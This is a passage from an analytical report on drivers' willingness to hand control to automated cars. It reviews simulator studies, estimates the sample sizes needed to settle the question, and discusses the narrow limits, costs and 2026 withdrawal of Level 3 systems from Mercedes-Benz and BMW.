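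What people say about their habits may not match what they do in an experiment. In the Liège study of cruise control, nine of the 29 drivers told Halin and colleagues they did not regularly use driving automation, including four who said they never used it. Their main reasons included disliking it, wanting full control, not needing it and forgetting to switch it on. Yet 26 of the 29 were in favour of such features, and every driver switched on the cruise control in at least two of their six simulated drives. The drivers who normally avoided it may have felt they were expected to use it. If an experiment makes reluctant people act like everyone else, its estimate of how much of the variation in choice lies between people will be too low.

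### Habits tied to a place

A driver may have consistent habits without being generally keen or reluctant to hand over control. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) covers 17 people using a system that controls the car's speed. Most raised the set speed above the legal limit at least once, but two never did. Five drivers made more than half of the interventions to speed up earlier when approaching a higher speed limit.

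If all 17 drivers had intervened equally often, any five would have made about 29% of these interventions. But the researchers picked out the five after seeing who intervened most, and the most active five would have more than an equal share even if they differed from the rest only by chance. The drivers also had different commutes, and a person whose route has no sharp bends can't intervene in one. The paper acknowledges this and recommends comparing drivers on the same route.

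*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis in which individual drivers intervened consistently only in particular places. Someone might always slow the car in a few curves on their commute but leave it alone in similar ones.

This is a problem for the models used in Toronto and Munich, which assume that lasting differences between people apply in every situation, or at least in every situation of the same type. If a commuter always hands over control on the straight stretch after the airport and never before the tunnel, a passenger who knew the route could predict every choice, but the choices would look random in a model that records only weather, traffic and light.

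Schwager and colleagues used this finding to design a system that adjusts its speed at each place where the driver has intervened. In a simulator study with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance, drivers intervened less often with the adaptive system than with the original and were more satisfied with it. This suggests that their preferences lasted from one drive to the next. But most drivers may have wanted the same changes, so the study doesn't show that preferences differed between drivers. Giving some participants a speed profile that the system had learned from somebody else would test that.

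### What sample would settle it

To measure how much people differ in their willingness to hand control to the car, researchers need more people and more choices from each person. The table shows how precisely each design could estimate the share of variation that comes from differences between people, if the true share is 23%. The ranges are rough because they rely on a standard approximation for the precision of an intraclass correlation.

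| Design | Drivers | Choices each | Total choices | Likely range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto experiment | 68 | about 2.5 | 172 | 0% to 49% |
| Small commuting study | 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 12% to 34% |
| Large field study | 120 | 40 | 4,800 | 18% to 29% |
| Many drivers, fewer drives | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 17% to 29% |

The last two designs are about equally precise, although one needs less than half as many choices. Once each person has made about ten choices, recruiting more people improves precision more than asking the same people to drive again.

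The small commuting study resembles *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, in which people drove to work in a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks and drove without automation one day a week. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* puts the sample at 30 drivers aged 18 to 55. Two commutes on each of the other four weekdays would give about 50 trips per person. The large field study is the same size as NHTSA's, in which 120 drivers each had a car for four weeks. A Level 3 version of either study would give a useful estimate if the car also recorded when its system was available.

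Finding out whether people react differently to a particular condition would take a larger sample. Suppose having a task raises the log odds of a handover by an amount that varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each person made ten drives with a task and ten without, the estimated effect for one person would have a standard error of about 1, twice that standard deviation. Researchers would need at least 300 drivers, or 6,000 drives in total, to have a good chance of detecting the variation.

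The drives should also take place on different days, because someone who hands over control four times in one afternoon may just be tired. In Toronto, each person made all their drives in a single session. Researchers could then use each person's first ten drives to predict their next ten. If knowing how often a driver handed over in the first ten made the predictions better than those based only on the driver's traits and the conditions, the difference between drivers would be real and lasting enough for a car to learn.

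## Do drivers hand over in real Level 3 cars?

Owners of Level 3 cars could provide the many repeated choices that the simulator studies lack, because they can hand over control on any commute with suitable traffic. But carmakers have sold few of these cars, and the systems work in so few situations that even an owner who used them at every chance would still do most of the driving by hand.

### The systems sold so far

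In July 2021, the most advanced features in most cars stopped at Level 2, and Fortune (2021) named the Honda Legend, sold in Japan, as a rare exception. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's system, Drive Pilot, that December. Wessling (2022) reported that sales began in May 2022, in the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for its 7 Series.

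According to Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT* product page, German owners first activate the system in an app and watch a training video. On an approved stretch of motorway, in heavy traffic or a jam, a white light on the steering wheel buttons shows that the car is ready. The driver presses the buttons, and a turquoise light comes on when the car is driving. In the United States, drivers could use the system only in heavy traffic, by day, below 40 mph (64 km/h) and on certain freeways in California and Nevada, according to Fortune (2024).

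BMW's system worked on motorways with physically separated carriageways, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMWBLOG adds that it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C, but does not list darkness as a restriction. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, lists fine weather, daylight and detailed map coverage as conditions for Drive Pilot.

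| | Drive Pilot, Germany | Drive Pilot, United States | Personal Pilot L3, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h from the end of 2024 | 64 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Light and weather | Daylight, fine weather | Daylight, fine weather | No rain, no wintry conditions below 3°C |
| Price | €5,000 to €9,000 | $2,500 a year | About €6,000 |
| Offered in new cars | From May 2022 | Reached buyers by April 2024 | From March 2024 |
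| Dropped from the revised model | S-Class, January 2026 | S-Class, January 2026 | 7 Series, April 2026 |

Sources differ on some prices. BMWBLOG gives €5,110 for BMW's option, for example, against heise's €6,000.

These limits rule out most of the scenarios the Toronto drivers faced. Only two of the 16 combined daylight, a clear sky and heavy traffic, and people handed over control in 18 of the 25 drives in those two scenarios (72%). They handed over most often at night when they had something else to do (93%), but Drive Pilot doesn't work at night.

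### How much of a week is left

Suppose a German commuter drives seven hours a week, made up of ten half-hour commutes and two hours of errands in town. Each commute includes 20 minutes on the motorway, where traffic drops below 60 km/h for eight minutes. Suppose also that the weather is good enough 70% of the time and that 75% of the slow traffic comes in daylight. These numbers are this report's assumptions, and so is the second driver in the table, who meets a jam on only two commutes a week.

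| Driving time per week | Jam on every commute | Jam on two commutes |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 420 minutes | 420 minutes |
| On the motorway | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| On the motorway below 60 km/h | 80 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Also in suitable weather | 56 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Also in daylight | 42 minutes | 8 minutes |

If both drivers hand over control at every opportunity, a system that needs daylight will do 10% of the first driver's weekly driving and 2% of the second driver's. Without the daylight limit, the shares are 13% and 3%. In the Nottingham study, automation was available for about two-thirds of each commute, and in the Toronto and Monash experiments drivers did not have to wait for a traffic jam to use it.

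The higher speed limit raises the share only a little. If the first driver also spends five minutes of each commute in heavy traffic moving at 60 to 95 km/h, the share rises from 10% to 16%. A system that worked at up to 130 km/h in any weather and light could drive for all 200 motorway minutes, or 48% of the week's driving, with no change in the driver's willingness to use it.

Narrow limits may also make drivers less willing to hand over when they can. A driver who expects eight minutes of slow traffic, and doesn't know exactly when it will end, has little reason to start a film or open a laptop. According to S&P Global (2026), the early systems also deactivated regularly, which disappointed customers.

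### The retreat of 2026

*Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 'eyes-off' driving feature* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in January that the revised S-Class would come with a Level 2 system instead of Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that the company had reassessed the value to customers and the US rules, which require approval state by state. Upgrading the Level 2 system to Level 3 would mostly mean adding backups for the steering, brakes and power supply, so the maker has to pay for more than extra sensors.

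BMW confirmed in March that it was dropping its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for the company to make a profit, BMWBLOG reports. In November the company again blamed weak demand but said it was still developing Level 3, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had already shelved its system in 2025. S&P Global attributes the decision to high cost, complex testing and limited consumer interest.

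Mercedes-Benz has given differing accounts of its plans for Level 3. In June, Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz told Dickmann (2026) that feedback on Drive Pilot had been very positive but that customers wanted it to do more. He said Level 3 would return soon, at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. In November the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that being first with a technology doesn't mean meeting customers' needs. 快科技 reports that the company now plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030.

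### New systems in China and the United States

While the German makers withdrew, others announced plans. *China's L3 autonomous driving adoption tipped to top 35% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that China is widening its trials of automated cars and preparing for commercial use. The forecast in the title concerns how many cars will have Level 3, so even if it came true, it wouldn't tell us how often people use the system. A carmaker can raise the adoption figure by fitting Level 3 as standard.

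Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. Many drivers there may be willing to use it, since 60% of the Chinese respondents in the L3Pilot survey intended to use a Level 3 car. But S&P Global notes that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3. Drivers who must keep their hands on the wheel could watch a film but not easily type a message, so other tasks may give them less reason to hand over control than in the experiments.

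General Motors will let drivers look away from the road on motorways, first in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV, and later in its petrol SUVs and pickups, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Early reports described a mapped network of about 965,000 km, with a person still needed for exits and complicated city streets. Only a few US states currently allow this kind of driving, and GM has not announced a price.

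GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label and says the company wants a system that is safe without continuous supervision. If GM's car could always cope by itself when nobody responded, its drivers would not have to take over at short notice, as Level 3 drivers do, and experiments on Level 3 might underestimate how willingly they hand over control. The difference may be small if they still have to take over at every exit, although they can at least plan for an exit.

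### Why weak sales don't show refusal

BMW's explanation is about profit, which depends on how many people buy the option, its price and what it costs to build, not on how often owners use it. Someone who would use it in every traffic jam might still decide it isn't worth €6,000.

A rough price per hour shows why. If the first commuter above, with 56 suitable minutes a week in a BMW, keeps the car for three years and commutes 46 weeks a year, she gets about 129 hours of automated driving, at €47 an hour. The second gets about 26 hours, at more than €230 an hour. This report's calculation ignores any effect on resale value. In the United States, where Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year and worked only in daylight, the first commuter would pay about $78 an hour.

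BMW's rival Level 2 system costs €1,450 in the iX3, an electric SUV. It steers and controls speed at up to 130 km/h, and the driver can let go of the wheel but must watch the road. If it worked on all of the first commuter's motorway driving, it would cost her about €3 an hour. An hour of Level 2 is worth less to someone who wants to read, because she has to keep watching the traffic. But many buyers may still prefer Level 2 if it helps them for the whole trip and Level 3 takes over for only a few minutes.

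This explanation fits BMW better than Mercedes-Benz. BMW already offered hands-free Level 2 driving on German motorways with its previous generation of cars, so its customers had an alternative. The new Mercedes-Benz system, which can drive from one address to another under supervision, was not yet on sale in Germany when the company dropped Drive Pilot. The company planned to launch it in Stuttgart and Munich by the end of 2026, according to CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* (2026). The new system may explain why Mercedes-Benz changed its plans, but not why few Germans had bought Drive Pilot.

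The makers also had reasons to stop. S&P Global points out that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. Few countries have written the international Level 3 rules into national law, so makers have fewer sales over which to spread the development cost. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that the narrow limits and the price kept BMW's system a novelty for most buyers, and that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of returning control to the driver.

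Weak sales are still some evidence about drivers' willingness to hand over. People who buy a 7 Series or an S-Class can afford an extra €6,000 more easily than most, and many of them presumably value their time highly. If even they don't want the option, looking away from the road in a jam may be worth less to drivers than carmakers assumed. Some buyers may also have distrusted the car, and sales figures can't distinguish them from buyers who wanted the system but rarely met a jam.

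### What owners' data would add

Nobody seems to have published records of how often owners switch on a Level 3 system. The closest figure from a carmaker is for BMW's Level 2 Highway Assistant, which BMW says its customers have used to drive more than 200 million km hands-free. That total could come from 100,000 people driving 2,000 km each or a million people driving 200 km each. It also leaves out the distance over which they could have used the system but didn't.

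A useful log would record each time the system became available, how long it stayed available, and whether the driver switched it on. In a Mercedes-Benz, a white light shows that the system is available, and the driver presses buttons to switch it on. Suppose two owners each use automation for 30 minutes a week. If it was available to one for 35 minutes and to the other for 120, the first used it for 86% of the available time and the second for 25%. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars to record when the system switches on and off, but not when it was available and the driver left it off.

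Researchers could use such logs to check whether rain deters drivers more when the risk of crashing is real, and whether drivers use Level 3 less over time, as the people who borrowed Volvos in Boston did with Level 2.

Owners chose to pay for the system, though, so their handover rate would probably overstate how willing other drivers are to hand over. Lending Level 3 cars to people who hadn't bought one would help, as would data from Mercedes-Benz's subscription, which is free for the first month and can be cancelled monthly after that. If people used Drive Pilot at most opportunities during the trial and then cancelled, the likelier reason would be price or the system's narrow limits. If they ignored the white light, they would have been reluctant to hand over.

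Logs also don't record why somebody pressed the button, whereas the Toronto researchers could test one reason by deciding who had a task. Mercedes-Benz's decision to raise its system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h at the end of 2024 could allow a similar test. Existing customers get new functions free, so many of the same people could have used the same car on the same roads under both limits. If they accepted a larger share of offers once the car could keep driving for longer, the short stretches available before would have been part of why they had declined.
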